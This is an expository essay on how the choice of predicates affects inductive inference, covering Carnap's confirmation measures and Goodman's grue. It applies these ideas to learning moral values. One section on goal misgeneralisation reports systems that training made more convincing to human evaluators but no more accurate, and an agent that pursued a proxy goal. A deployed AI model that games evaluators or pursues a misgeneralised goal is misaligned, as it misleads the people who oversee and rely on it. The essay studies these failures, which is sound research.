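# How the choice of predicates shapes inductive inference and the extension of learned values

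## Predicates, priors and learned values

An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives the example of dark clouds, which support the expectation of rain without guaranteeing it. David Hume argued in 1739 that nothing could justify such inferences. People still make them, and this raises a narrower question: which of the possible continuations does a run of observations support?

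How a learner generalises from observations depends partly on how it describes them. A predicate is an expression, such as "is ripe", for a property that a thing or case may have. Two learners who agree about every case they have seen can form opposite expectations about the next one if they describe the cases with different predicates. Philosophers first worked this out for coloured marbles and emeralds. It also holds for value judgements, which people and trained machines learn from a limited number of verdicts and then have to extend to acts that no verdict covers.

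### Two rules and a harmless lie

Suppose a learner has heard a long series of moral verdicts. Every act the judges called wrong was a lie (L) and did harm (H). For example, a seller swore that a car's faulty brakes were sound, and the buyer crashed. No act they called acceptable was a lie or did harm. The next act is a harmless lie, in which a guest tells the cook that a dull soup was delicious.

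"Lies are wrong" and "harmful acts are wrong" both fit every verdict so far, if each is read as a complete rule that permits all other acts, but they imply different verdicts about the guest.

| Kind of act | Verdict so far | "Lies are wrong" | "Harmful acts are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful lie | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Neither a lie nor harmful | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Harmless lie | none | wrong | acceptable |
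| Harmful act without a lie | none | acceptable | wrong |

Adding a thousand more harmful lies to the series would not rule out either rule, because the two give different verdicts only on kinds of act that the series leaves out. "An act is wrong if it is both a lie and harmful" also fits the verdicts, as does "an act is wrong if it is either". The example is artificial, because real people hear reasons along with verdicts and hold opinions about lying and harm before anyone instructs them. Leaving those out shows how little the verdicts alone narrow the choice of rule.

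### Priors and inductive bias

When several generalizations fit the training examples, a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them. Computer scientists call this basis an inductive bias, and they use the term neutrally. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the usage to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Knowledge of the subject can supply such a basis, and so can a preference for simple rules. Two shoppers who have each had three sour green apples from the same market stall may have different inductive biases, so that one stops buying green apples and the other stops buying from that stall.

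A prior is the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses, or its preferences among them, before seeing the evidence. Two doctors may read the same positive allergy test and still disagree about whether the patient is allergic, because one thought the allergy likely beforehand and the other thought it very rare. In Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as the revision of probabilities, inductive bias enters through the prior. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) recommends a Bayesian analysis because every learning method has to make restrictive assumptions, and the analysis shows where they are made.

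*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) finds that useful inference requires an uneven prior. It considers a statistician who tries to avoid bias by giving the same probability to every possible function from inputs to outputs. The running example shows why this fails. Suppose the learner starts with equal confidence in every way of assigning "wrong" or "acceptable" to the four kinds of act. The verdicts eliminate every rule that makes a harmful lie acceptable, or that makes an act wrong when it is neither a lie nor harmful. Four equally probable rules remain, and two of them make the guest's harmless lie wrong. After any number of such verdicts, the learner is exactly as unsure about the harmless lie as it was at the start.

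A bias can still be worse than none. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that at least one of the generalisations that fit the data will be wrong about every new case. The two rules about lying and harm are an example. If harm is what makes an act wrong, a learner who has settled on "lies are wrong" misjudges both harmless lies and harmful acts that involve no lie, and would do better by tossing a coin.

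### Language and representation

The even prior depended on a choice of predicates. The predicates "is a lie" and "is harmful" divided acts into four kinds. Adding a third, "breaks a promise", would have made eight.

In logicians' technical sense, a language is the set of primitive predicates that a learner uses to describe cases, and it need not be spoken or written. The learner takes primitive predicates as basic and uses them to define others. A librarian who shelves books by subject and author uses a different language, in this sense, from a child who sorts the same books by colour and size.

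A representation plays the same part inside a person or a machine. It is the set of internal features the learner uses to encode a case. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from across a street, though few could describe it. In an artificial neural network, the features are patterns of numbers that emerge in training, and engineers cannot simply read them like a list of words. Features also differ in prominence, which a list of predicates does not capture. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that how salient a feature is to an agent affects how the agent's learned goal carries over to new situations, but noted that much longer training might weaken the effect.

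### One method in several languages

An inductive method is language dependent if it gives different answers when the same facts are expressed in different predicates. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, illustrates this with a deliberately silly method that favours whichever hypothesis affirms more predicates. The method favours the hypothesis that a door is open in a language with a primitive predicate for "open", and the hypothesis that it is closed in a language with a primitive predicate for "closed", even though both languages can describe the same doors.

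A more sensible method has the same difficulty with the guest's lie. It compares the new act with past acts on each primitive predicate and returns the verdict of the acts that match it on more predicates. An act is "paired" if it is a harmful lie or if it is neither a lie nor harmful. Every past act, wrong or acceptable, was paired, but the guest's lie is not.

| Primitive predicates | What the guest's lie shares with the wrong acts | What it shares with the acceptable acts | Answer |
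|---|---|---|---|
| "lie", "harmful" | being a lie | being harmless | undecided |
| "lie", "paired" | being a lie | nothing | wrong |
| "harmful", "paired" | nothing | being harmless | acceptable |

Any two of these predicates can define the third, so all three languages can state the same facts. "Paired" sounds contrived to anyone who grew up with "harmful". But a learner who started with "lie" and "paired" would have to define a harmful act as one that is both a lie and paired, or neither, and might find that definition contrived.

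Language dependence differs from underdetermination, which is the fact that several hypotheses fit the same data. Underdetermination can arise within a single language, as when "lies are wrong" and "harmful acts are wrong" both fit the same cases. If a method ranked these hypotheses in one fixed order however anyone described the cases, the data would still fit both, but the method would not be language-dependent.

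Language dependence is a property of methods of inference and has little to do with anyone's native language. It can lead two people who grew up speaking the same English to different conclusions, and it can affect a machine that has no words. Whether English or Mandarin shapes the thought of its speakers is a separate, psychological question, which researchers can study by comparing groups of speakers.

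The learners need not disagree about the facts either. If one person suspects the flattery later hurt the cook and another doubts it, they can ask the cook. But learners with different primitive predicates may agree that the guest lied, that nobody suffered and what the judges decided in every earlier case, and still judge the lie about the soup differently.

Language and prior can have overlapping effects. A learner may treat lying as the mark of wrongness because its primitive predicates bias an otherwise neutral method toward that conclusion, or because its prior over rules about lies and harm gives "lies are wrong" the higher probability. Titelbaum's general argument covers both cases. He argues that evidence can favour one hypothesis over another, beyond what it logically entails, only if something already privileges certain properties, and that a preferred language is one of several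 things that could do so. He adds that the problem arises for any account of how people should draw conclusions from evidence, not just for formal systems.

### Goal misgeneralisation and misspecified rewards

Engineers train many artificial agents by scoring their actions with a numerical reward and using an algorithm to make high-reward behaviour more common. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It can happen even when every reward in training was correct.

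A misspecified reward is a different fault. Suppose trainers care only about harm but carelessly reward a machine for condemning harmless lies. If the machine then condemns the guest, it has learned what they taught it, and the mistake is in the scoring. More careful trainers might score every verdict correctly but train their machine only on harmful lies and harmless truths. It may also condemn the guest, but these trainers have no score to correct. They would have to add new kinds of case, including harmless lies, or change the learner's inductive bias.

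Both faults have occurred in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions systems that feedback made more convincing to human evaluators but no more accurate, and an agent that had always found a coin in one place and still went there after researchers moved it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two faults by the specification, which is incorrect in the first case and underspecified in the second. Usage varies, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists underspecification among the causes of a misspecified goal and attributes misgeneralisation to limited training data. It also notes that a single system can have both faults.

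*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) draws what is probably the clearest dividing line: whether the system received correct feedback during training. Its definition excludes breakdowns in which the system loses its competence and does nothing coherent. It requires only behaviour that fits the unintended goal, not a hidden desire in the machine. According to the paper, when two learned functions do equally well in training, inductive biases and chance (such as the random numbers training starts from) determine which one the engineers get.

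Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the underlying condition formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both across all the conditions available for training. They prove that if the objectives diverge badly elsewhere, and the training procedure may produce any agent that does perfectly in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective in the new conditions. The result establishes that this risk exists but does not give its probability. It also assumes that developers and agent share the same set of variables, and that questions refer to those variables in a shared language. The theorem therefore concerns underdetermination within a fixed language and does not cover an agent that classifies cases differently from its developers, a problem they leave to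 later work.

Logicians faced the problem of differing descriptions long before anyone trained such agents. From 1942 Rudolf Carnap worked on an inductive logic that would state how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and in 1950, as Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus record in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2026), he wrote that this degree of support is relative to the language system as well as to the evidence. Nelson Goodman had already objected, in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), that describing the same observations in two ways seemed to give one prediction two different degrees of support. Goodman granted that people select some patterns and project them onto new cases, but said the practical criteria they use had so far "escaped discovery and formulation". Carnap and Goodman wanted to know what determines the inference from the marbles already drawn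 to the next one. Anyone who trains a machine on moral verdicts needs to know the same about its inference from the agreed acts to the guest's lie. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) likewise argues that machine-learning researchers now face questions akin to Goodman's. The parallel is limited because drawing the next marble settles which prediction was right, while a learner that misjudges the guest may find out only from the people whose values it was meant to extend.

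## How Carnap's probabilities change with the choice of predicates

Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) outlines a system that gives an exact probability for a prediction, given stated evidence. It covers only very simple languages, but within them the user has nothing to decide except the predicates. This makes the system good for measuring language dependence, because anyone can change the predicates, keep the same observations and see how much the probability changes.

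Carnap separated two meanings of "probability". One is a long-run frequency, found by counting, such as the share of a factory's light bulbs that fail within a year. The other is the degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h. He called this the degree of confirmation, wrote it c(h, e), and thought of it as partial logical implication. Its value is 1 if e implies h and 0 if e contradicts h, and his system supplies the values in between.

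### Weighing the possible worlds

Take a world of four marbles, a, b, c and d, and a language with one primitive predicate, "is blue". A state-description lists, for each marble, whether it is blue. There are sixteen state-descriptions, and each describes one complete way this world could be.

Every state-description receives a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weight m of any other statement is the sum of the weights of the state-descriptions in which it is true. The degree of confirmation follows by division:

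c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e)

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is the share of the total weight of the worlds where the evidence is true that belongs to worlds where the hypothesis is also true. This probability depends on the weights, and the laws of probability permit any positive weights that sum to 1. Carnap considered those laws useless for application without further rules.

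His next rule, symmetry among individuals, requires two state-descriptions to have the same weight if they differ only in which marbles are blue. So "all but d are blue" weighs as much as "all but c are blue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician W. E. Johnson had stated the same condition in 1924. Statisticians, following Bruno de Finetti, call it exchangeability, meaning that the order or identity of the observed individuals doesn't affect their joint probability. Someone who has drawn three blue marbles and two others should have the same expectation about the next one, whatever order the five came out in.

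Exchangeability is a sensible requirement for a well-shaken jar, but a poor one if the shopkeeper filled the jar in layers with the blue marbles on top. Carnap later restricted the requirement to individuals that the language does not already distinguish by their position or known features. Many Bayesians go further and treat exchangeability as an assumption that suits some data and that a rational person may reject for other data.

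Symmetry requires state-descriptions with the same number of blue marbles to have equal weight, so the sixteen state-descriptions fall into five groups. Carnap called the description of such a group a structure-description, because it gives the number of individuals of each kind without identifying them. Symmetry leaves open how much weight each group has, and Carnap gave them all the same weight. The resulting measure is m*, and c* is the degree of confirmation calculated from it.

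| Blue marbles out of four | State-descriptions in the group | Weight of the group under m* | Weight of each state-description under m* | Weight of each if all sixteen are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

Suppose that a, b and c turn out to be blue. The two remaining state-descriptions are the one in which all four marbles are blue, with weight 1/5, and the one in which every marble but d is blue, with weight 1/20. These weights add up to 1/4, so the probability that d is blue is 1/5 divided by 1/4, or 4/5, up from 1/2 before any observations.

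Learning is possible with m* because it puts extra weight on uniform worlds. The one state-description for "all blue" gets a probability of one fifth, while the same probability is divided among the six state-descriptions for "two blue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap offered this extra weight as a replacement for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform. It is an inductive bias that a learner who uses m* has before seeing any marbles.

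Carnap thought there were compelling reasons for the symmetry rule. He had no such argument for the rule that gives structure-descriptions equal weight, since they plainly differ in logical form. He said that only the consequences of c* could justify choosing it.

### Why equal weights for state-descriptions prevent learning

If every state-description has the same weight, as in the last column of the table, the three blue marbles do not affect the prediction. The two remaining state-descriptions weigh 1/16 each, so the probability that d is blue is still 1/2. This measure may look fairer than m*, and Carnap admitted that it is even simpler. He thought Ludwig Wittgenstein had this measure in mind in the *Tractatus*.

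Carnap's example has 101 individuals and one predicate, P. An observer finds that the first hundred individuals are P. Two of the 2^101 state-descriptions fit this evidence, one in which the last individual is P and one in which it is not. The measure gives them equal weight, so the probability that the last individual is P is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if fifty of the hundred had been P, or none. Carnap wrote that to adopt this measure would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

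The learner who started with equal confidence in every moral rule failed in the same way. Carnap's example also shows that exchangeability is not enough for learning, because the equal-weight measure is exchangeable and still prevents learning. Under exchangeability, seeing another blue marble never lowers the probability that the next one is blue, but may leave that probability unchanged.

### Cells, width and the prediction rule

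Most languages have more than one predicate. If we add "is rough" to "is blue", a marble can be blue and rough, blue and smooth, rough but not blue, or neither. We call these most specific kinds cells; Carnap called them Q-properties. A language with p logically independent primitive predicates has k = 2^p cells, and each thing falls into exactly one. A structure-description then states how many things are in each cell.

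The width of a property, w, is the number of cells it covers. "Blue" has width 2 in the language with four cells, and "blue and rough" has width 1. Suppose that someone has examined s things and found that s1 of them have a property of width w. Carnap showed that the probability that the next thing has it is

c* = (s1 + w) / (s + k)

The formula has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation to each of the k cells. Before any real observation, the probability is w/k, the property's relative width. As observations accumulate, the probability moves towards s1/s, the frequency in the sample.

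Carnap introduced width to repair a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which put the probability at (s1 + 1)/(s + 2) for any property, and so at 1/2 before any observation. That leads to contradictions. If "blue and rough" and "blue and smooth" each have probability 1/2, "blue" must have probability 1, but the rule also makes it 1/2. Under c*, the two narrower properties start at 1/4 each and "blue" starts at 1/2, which is their sum.

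Carnap called the neglect of width a decisive defect of the classical theory. A predicate's width is the number of cells it covers, which depends on the language. Taking width into account made Laplace's rule consistent, but it therefore also made the probabilities depend on which predicates the language contains.

### Adding predicates without adding observations

Suppose again that three marbles have all been blue and that we know nothing else about them. The table below gives the probability that the fourth is blue as we add predicates to the language.

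| Independent primitive predicates | Cells (k) | Width of "blue" (w) | Probability that the fourth marble is blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5/7, about 0.71 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7/11, about 0.64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 515/1027, about 0.50 |

No one looked at another marble between rows, or even checked whether the three marbles were rough. With ten predicates, the calculation adds 1,024 imaginary marbles, half of them blue, to the three real ones. The observer therefore ends up with almost the same probabilities as one who gives state-descriptions equal weights.

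In a world of two marbles where "blue" is the only predicate, there are three structure-descriptions: both marbles are blue, one is, or neither is. The marbles match in two of the three, so the probability that the second is blue if the first is blue is 2/3. *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic* (Kaneko, 2012) works through the case of two individuals and two predicates, which has sixteen state-descriptions and ten structure-descriptions. The marbles match in whether they are blue in only six of the ten, and the probability falls to 3/5. m* gives more weight to worlds that are uniform in every respect the language can describe. Each new predicate adds ways for the marbles to differ, which weakens the preference for worlds of uniform colour.

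Adding the predicate "left the factory on a Tuesday" lowers the probability given by c* exactly as much as adding "rough" does. A defender of c* might answer that someone who can distinguish marbles in many ways should be slower to expect uniformity. That would be reasonable if the new predicates had some bearing on colour, but the formula gives the same reduction whether they do or not. Carnap required a language to cover every observable respect in which things differ, but this requirement of completeness would limit such additions only if someone knew what those respects were.

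More marbles would reduce the disagreement. After ten thousand blue ones, an observer with one predicate is almost certain that the next will be blue, and an observer with ten predicates gives it a probability of about 0.95. For a property that keeps turning up in the sample, the choice of predicates matters most when there is little evidence.

### A change of predicates that makes no difference

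Some changes of language leave c* unchanged. For example, an observer could keep "blue" but replace "rough" with "matched", which describes a marble that is either both blue and rough or neither.

The new predicates divide the marbles into the same four cells as the old ones. A blue marble is matched if it is rough and unmatched if it is smooth, and the reverse holds for marbles that aren't blue. "Blue" still covers two of the cells, and every value of c* stays the same.

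In this respect c* improves on counting shared predicates, which gave a different answer about the guest's lie when "paired" replaced "harmful". That replacement would not affect c*, because the calculation uses only the cells, not the words that define them. Changing the cells themselves does affect c*, as when a language gains or loses a distinction.

### The λ-continuum

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap put c* into a larger collection of methods. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, reconstructs the step. Any prediction rule of this general kind is an average of two quantities, the observed frequency s1/s and the relative width w/k. Carnap gave the frequency the weight s, the number of observations, and gave the relative width a weight λ (lambda) for the user to choose:

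(s1 + λw/k) / (s + λ)

In effect, λ is a number of imaginary observations spread evenly over the cells. If λ = k, each cell gets one and the formula is that of c*. The smaller λ is, the fewer real observations it takes to outweigh the imaginary ones. At λ = 0, which Carnap treated as a limiting case, the probability is the observed frequency, so three blue marbles out of three would make it certain that the fourth was blue. As λ grows without limit, the influence of the real observations shrinks to zero and the method approaches the equal-weight measure.

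The textbook chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability* describes λ as an expectation about the world. A small value suits someone who expects a few kinds of thing to be much more common than the rest, and a large value suits someone who expects all kinds to be about equally common. On this reading, choosing λ is part of choosing a prior.

French notes that Carnap allowed λ either to vary with the number of cells or to stay fixed. A fixed λ removes the effect of added predicates. "Blue" covers half the cells however many independent yes-or-no predicates a language has, so w/k remains 1/2. With λ = 2, the probability that the fourth marble is blue is 4/5 in every row of the previous table.

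Carnap's probabilities still depend on the choice of family, which is a set of predicates of which exactly one applies to each thing, such as the colours on a paint chart. In French's example, someone has drawn one red ball, one green ball and four blue ones from an urn. If the family is blue, red and green, the probability that the next ball is blue is (4 + λ/3)/(6 + λ). If the family is only blue and not blue, the probability is (4 + λ/2)/(6 + λ). With λ = 2, the results are 7/12 and 5/8.

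Both people saw the same six balls and chose the same λ, but their probabilities differ because one treats "blue" as one of three possibilities and the other as one of two. If the first person distinguished ten colours other than blue, the probability would fall to about 0.52. Keeping λ fixed doesn't prevent this, because the relative width of "blue" has changed. In his last work, Carnap allowed colours to have unequal widths, according to how much of a space of colours each one occupied.

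### The harmless lie in three languages

Suppose that in the moral example the judges have already considered twenty acts. Ten were harmful lies, which they called wrong, and ten were harmless acts that weren't lies, which they called acceptable. The next act is the guest's harmless lie about the soup. "Wrong" (W) can be a predicate of acts, just like "is a lie" (L) and "is harmful" (H).

In a footnote, Carnap gave a theorem for cases in which the observer already knows something about the new individual. Suppose the individual has a property of width w1, and the question is whether it also has a narrower property of width w2. Of the individuals in the sample, s1 have the broader property, and s2 of those have the narrower one as well. The probability is then

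(s2 + w2) / (s1 + w1)

This applies the earlier rule only to past cases that share everything the language records about the new case. For the guest's lie, the broader property is everything the learner can say about the act before hearing the verdict, and the narrower property adds that the act is wrong.

| Primitive predicates | The guest's act in this language | Past acts of that description | How many were wrong | Probability that it is wrong |
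|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, W | a lie | 10 | 10 | (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12 |
| H, W | a harmless act | 10 | 0 | (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/12 |
| L, H, W | a harmless lie | 0 | 0 | (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 1/2 |

A learner with only the predicates L and W cannot record harm, so it groups the guest's lie with the ten earlier lies, all of which were wrong. Lies fall into two cells, wrong and acceptable, and each cell starts with one imaginary observation. The probability that the guest's lie is wrong is therefore (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12.

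A learner with only H and W does not distinguish lies from other acts. It classifies the guest's act only as harmless, and all ten harmless acts so far were acceptable. The same arithmetic gives a probability of 1/12 that the guest's act is wrong.

With all three predicates there are eight cells. Two of them are for harmless lies, one for wrong ones and one for acceptable ones, and neither contains any past act. The twenty verdicts therefore don't affect the probability, which is the width of one cell divided by the width of two.

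With more verdicts of the same kinds, two of the learners would become more confident of opposite answers. After a thousand of each kind, the learners' probabilities would be 1001/1002, 1/1002 and still 1/2. In the marble example, by contrast, a long run of observations brought the probabilities given by different languages closer together.

None of these learners has adopted a general rule such as "lies are wrong", because Carnap's method predicts the next case directly from past ones. In the language with L and W, if the world contains a thousand acts and the learner has heard verdicts on these twenty, the probability that every lie among the thousand is wrong is 23/1003, or about 2 per cent. In an infinite world it would be zero. Carnap did not think this mattered much in practice. He argued that an engineer who trusts a law of mechanics is relying on it for a particular bridge, and need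 not believe that it holds without exception throughout the universe. Similarly, a learner can be fairly sure that the guest did wrong while assigning a very low probability to the rule that all lies are wrong.

### Why the richest language gives no guidance

An obvious objection to the comparison is that the three learners do not have the same evidence, because two of them have left out facts that the judges could see. Under Carnap's requirement of total evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to his 1950 book, people must base a degree of confirmation on everything relevant they know. So someone who knows which acts did harm may not ignore that fact just because they would get a firmer answer in a smaller language.

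The objection is sound. To find how much of the difference it explains, suppose the learner has all three predicates but no information about harm in the past cases or the new one. "Lie" then covers four cells, and "wrong lie" covers two, so the probability that the new lie is wrong is (10 + 2)/(10 + 4), or 6/7. Adding the predicate alone therefore lowers the probability from 11/12 to 6/7, and recording who suffered harm, and that nobody did in the guest's case, lowers it further to 1/2.

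Fixing λ removes only the smaller of these effects. With λ = 2, the probability is 21/22 whether or not the language contains the unused predicate. Once the learner records harm, the probability is again 1/2 for any positive λ, because the two empty cells have equal width. A learner who follows the requirement of total evidence will therefore use the language that includes harm, in which the evidence has no effect on the answer.

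This is because partial likeness does not affect the values of c*. The guest's lie resembles the ten wrong acts in being a lie and the ten acceptable acts in being harmless. People judging it would probably think one of those likenesses mattered more. Under c*, however, a harmless lie belongs to a different cell from a harmful lie, and no two cells are closer together than any others.

Carnap proved a theorem about inference by analogy, which applies only when the old act has every feature the learner has recorded of the new one. If the judges have condemned one harmful lie, for example, their verdict raises the probability that another harmful lie is wrong from 1/2 to 2/3. But when the learner knows that the new act differs in some respect, as the harmless lie does, the verdict on the old act has no effect on the probability that the new one is wrong.

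Even the figure of 1/2 depends on the choice of predicates, because it assumes two possible verdicts. If the learner sorted verdicts into "wrong", "permissible" and "admirable", harmless lies would cover three cells instead of two, and the probability that the guest's lie was wrong would be 1/3. This is the same problem as with the blue balls, and holding λ fixed does not solve it.

The richer language does have an advantage once relevant cases appear. Suppose the judges go on to accept five harmless lies. A learner with all three predicates now gives the next harmless lie a probability of 1/7 of being wrong, and still gives a harmful lie 11/12. A learner with only L and W has heard verdicts on fifteen lies, ten of which were judged wrong, and gives every new lie 11/17, whether or not it does harm. The small language allows bold predictions from few cases, but no number of further verdicts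 would enable this learner to separate harmful lies from harmless ones and correct the resulting errors.

Carnap's work on the variety of evidence also supports preferring new kinds of case to more of the old kind. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had doubted that any numerical degree of confirmation could properly account for variety, and had listed nine combinations of experiments on two kinds of specimen to show the difficulty. Carnap calculated the values of c* for them under some plausible assumptions. The law under test was more than four times as probable after a hundred favourable results split evenly between the two kinds as it was after two hundred with all but two from one kind. For a moral learner, a few verdicts on harmless lies would likewise be worth more than hundreds on harmful ones. But only a learner whose predicates separate the two kinds could tell that the sample lacked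 variety.

### What Carnap said about relativity to a language

Carnap acknowledged these effects and did not consider them a flaw. In the 1945 paper he described the observed frequency as the empirical factor in a prediction and relative width as the logical factor, which the rules of the language determine. In 1950 he wrote that degree of confirmation is relative to the language system and that it shares this feature with "all semantical concepts", which include truth.

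The truth of a sentence also depends on what its words mean, but this comparison does not remove the difficulty, because a correct translation preserves truth and can still change the degree of confirmation. For example, adding the word "rough" to the language does not change the meaning of "three marbles were blue" or "the fourth will be blue", but it lowers c* for the second sentence given the first from 4/5 to 5/7.

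Carnap treated the choice of a language as a practical matter. French reports that he thought any single fact could be represented in some language, but that no language could capture every aspect of the world, so the choice has to suit a purpose. He treated the choice of λ similarly in 1952, writing that a user dissatisfied with an inductive method may change it as one changes a saw or a car. He later preferred reasons of principle to this kind of trial and error. The chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability* counts dependence on language as a general difficulty for systems like his, but allows that the dependence may be unavoidable and that a theory may deserve credit for making it explicit.

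Experience can guide the choice when predictions can be checked against results. Someone who predicts the colours of marbles will soon find out which method does badly. The learner of moral verdicts could compare the three languages in this way only after hearing the judges' verdicts on harmless lies, which would be too late to help with the guest.

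## Goodman's objection and Carnap's replies

Replacing "rough" with "matched" did not change Carnap's probabilities, because both sets of predicates sort the marbles into the same cells. Goodman found a replacement that reverses a prediction, even though it too adds and removes no distinctions. He published it in *A Query on Confirmation*, a three-page comment on theories that Carnap, the philosopher Carl Hempel and others had just published.

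### The hundredth marble

Someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days ending on VE day in May 1945, and every marble is red (R). Most people would expect the next day's marble to be red too. In a language whose only primitive predicate is "red" there are two cells, so c* for this prediction is (99 + 1)/(99 + 2), or 100/101.

Goodman then introduced the predicate S. A marble is S if someone draws it by VE day and it is red, or draws it later and it is not red. All ninety-nine marbles drawn so far are S. In a language whose only primitive predicate is S, the same formula gives a probability of 100/101 that the hundredth marble is S. But that marble is drawn after VE day, so it is S only if it is not red, and the probability that it is red is now 1/101.

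R and S each cover one cell out of two, so width does not help choose between them. The rule that primitive predicates must be logically independent keeps R and S out of the same language, so no single system contradicts itself. But this rule does not help choose between them either, because, as Goodman pointed out, a language with S alone is as admissible as one with R alone.

The date is not essential either. In Goodman's second definition, a marble is S if it is red and not number 100, or if it is number 100 and not red. The numbers only name the marbles. Two worlds of a hundred marbles fit the evidence, and m* assigns them the following weights.

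| World | Marbles that are R | Weight in the language with R | Marbles that are S | Weight in the language with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hundred are red | 100 | 1/101 | 99 | 1/10,100 |
| All are red except number 100 | 99 | 1/10,100 | 100 | 1/101 |

Both observers put extra weight on the uniform world, but they disagree about which world is uniform.

Exchangeability depends on the predicate in the same way. An observer who uses R gives equal weight to all worlds in which exactly one marble is not red. An observer who uses S has to give the world in which every marble is red the same weight as the world in which only marbles 1 and 100 are not red, since each contains exactly one marble that is not S. The assumption that the identity of the marbles makes no difference is therefore always an assumption about some predicates and not others.

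An observer who wants to learn about the hundredth marble from the first ninety-nine has to give up exchangeability for at least one of R and S, though requiring it for both might seem fair. Suppose the bowl also holds a marble numbered 101. Exchangeability for S makes it as probable that marbles 100 and 101 are both red as that neither is. Exchangeability for R makes it as probable that only marble 100 is red as that only marble 101 is. Together, these imply that the hundredth marble is as likely to be red as not, whatever colour the first ninety-nine were.

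### Every third ball

Goodman's other example, which Hempel constructed after a conversation with Goodman and the logician W. V. Quine, raises the same problem without an odd predicate. An unfamiliar machine tosses up one ball a minute, and only every third ball is red. After watching ninety-six tosses, how confident should an observer be that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red?

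Goodman calculated the prediction's probability using a theory by Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which in this case simply uses the observed frequencies. If the observer describes single tosses, one in three has been red, and the prediction has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.15. If the observer treats each run of three tosses as one individual, all thirty-two individuals have shown the same pattern, and the probability is 1.

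Goodman remarked that Carnap's theory would give somewhat different numbers but leave the problem as it was. Under c* they come out like this.

| What counts as one individual | Primitive predicates | Individuals observed | Probability of non-red, non-red, red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toss | "red" | 96 | about 0.15 |
| A run of three tosses | "has the pattern non-red, non-red, red" | 32 | 33/34, about 0.97 |
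| A run of three tosses | "first ball red", "second ball red", "third ball red" | 32 | 33/40, about 0.83 |

The figure in the first row would hardly change after a million tosses, because exchangeability over single tosses makes their order irrelevant. The observer would estimate the proportion of red balls, one third, more and more precisely, but would never learn to expect the red one in third place.

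Goodman thought it would be fatal to reply that evidence should include everything observed, and so should include the order that the first description leaves out. Suppose the ninety-six colours had come in no regular order. If an observer treated the whole run as one individual and described it completely, there would be a single case with a single pattern, and the theory would give a probability of 1 to an exact repetition in the next ninety-six tosses. If the description also included the date of each toss, repetition would be impossible. The observer has to leave something out, and the theories gave no rule for deciding what.

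### Grue

The best-known version of the objection, in Goodman's book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), uses emeralds instead of marbles. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. It is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before t, or if it is green and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. No emerald has to change colour for the second to be true, because a green emerald examined before t remains both green and grue.

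Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances are grounds for expecting more, and he wanted a rule that would separate "green" from "grue". In a letter of July 1947, he told Quine and Morton White that he could usually say whether a given predicate was projectible, although he could not define the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) reproduces the letter.

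Hooker, in *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel*, concluded that grue very probably doesn't produce a formal contradiction in Hempel's theory of confirmation. The same evidence can confirm two hypotheses that disagree about unexamined emeralds without making the theory inconsistent. Hooker still thought the informal difficulty was serious and affected every theory of confirmation. Goodman had claimed that unless a definition of confirmation includes a test for which generalisations are lawlike, any data will confirm any prediction. He gave only examples, but Becker (1977) supplied a general argument in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*.

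The same construction works for moral verdicts. Call an act "wrong-for-now" if the judges rule on it before midnight tonight and it is wrong, or if they rule on it later and it is acceptable. Every harmful lie so far has been wrong-for-now. A learner who projects this predicate will conclude that a harmful lie judged tomorrow is acceptable. "Lies are wrong" and "harmful acts are wrong" conflicted only over kinds of act that the judges had never considered, but predicates like "wrong-for-now" create conflict even over harmful lies, which the judges have always ruled wrong.

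### Carnap's requirements for a language

A year after Goodman's paper, Carnap (1947), in *On the application of inductive logic*, answered by restricting the languages to which his system applies. MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, sets out the argument, which has five premises:

1. The primitive predicates are logically independent of one another.
2. Each of them stands for a simple property, one that nobody can analyse into simpler components.
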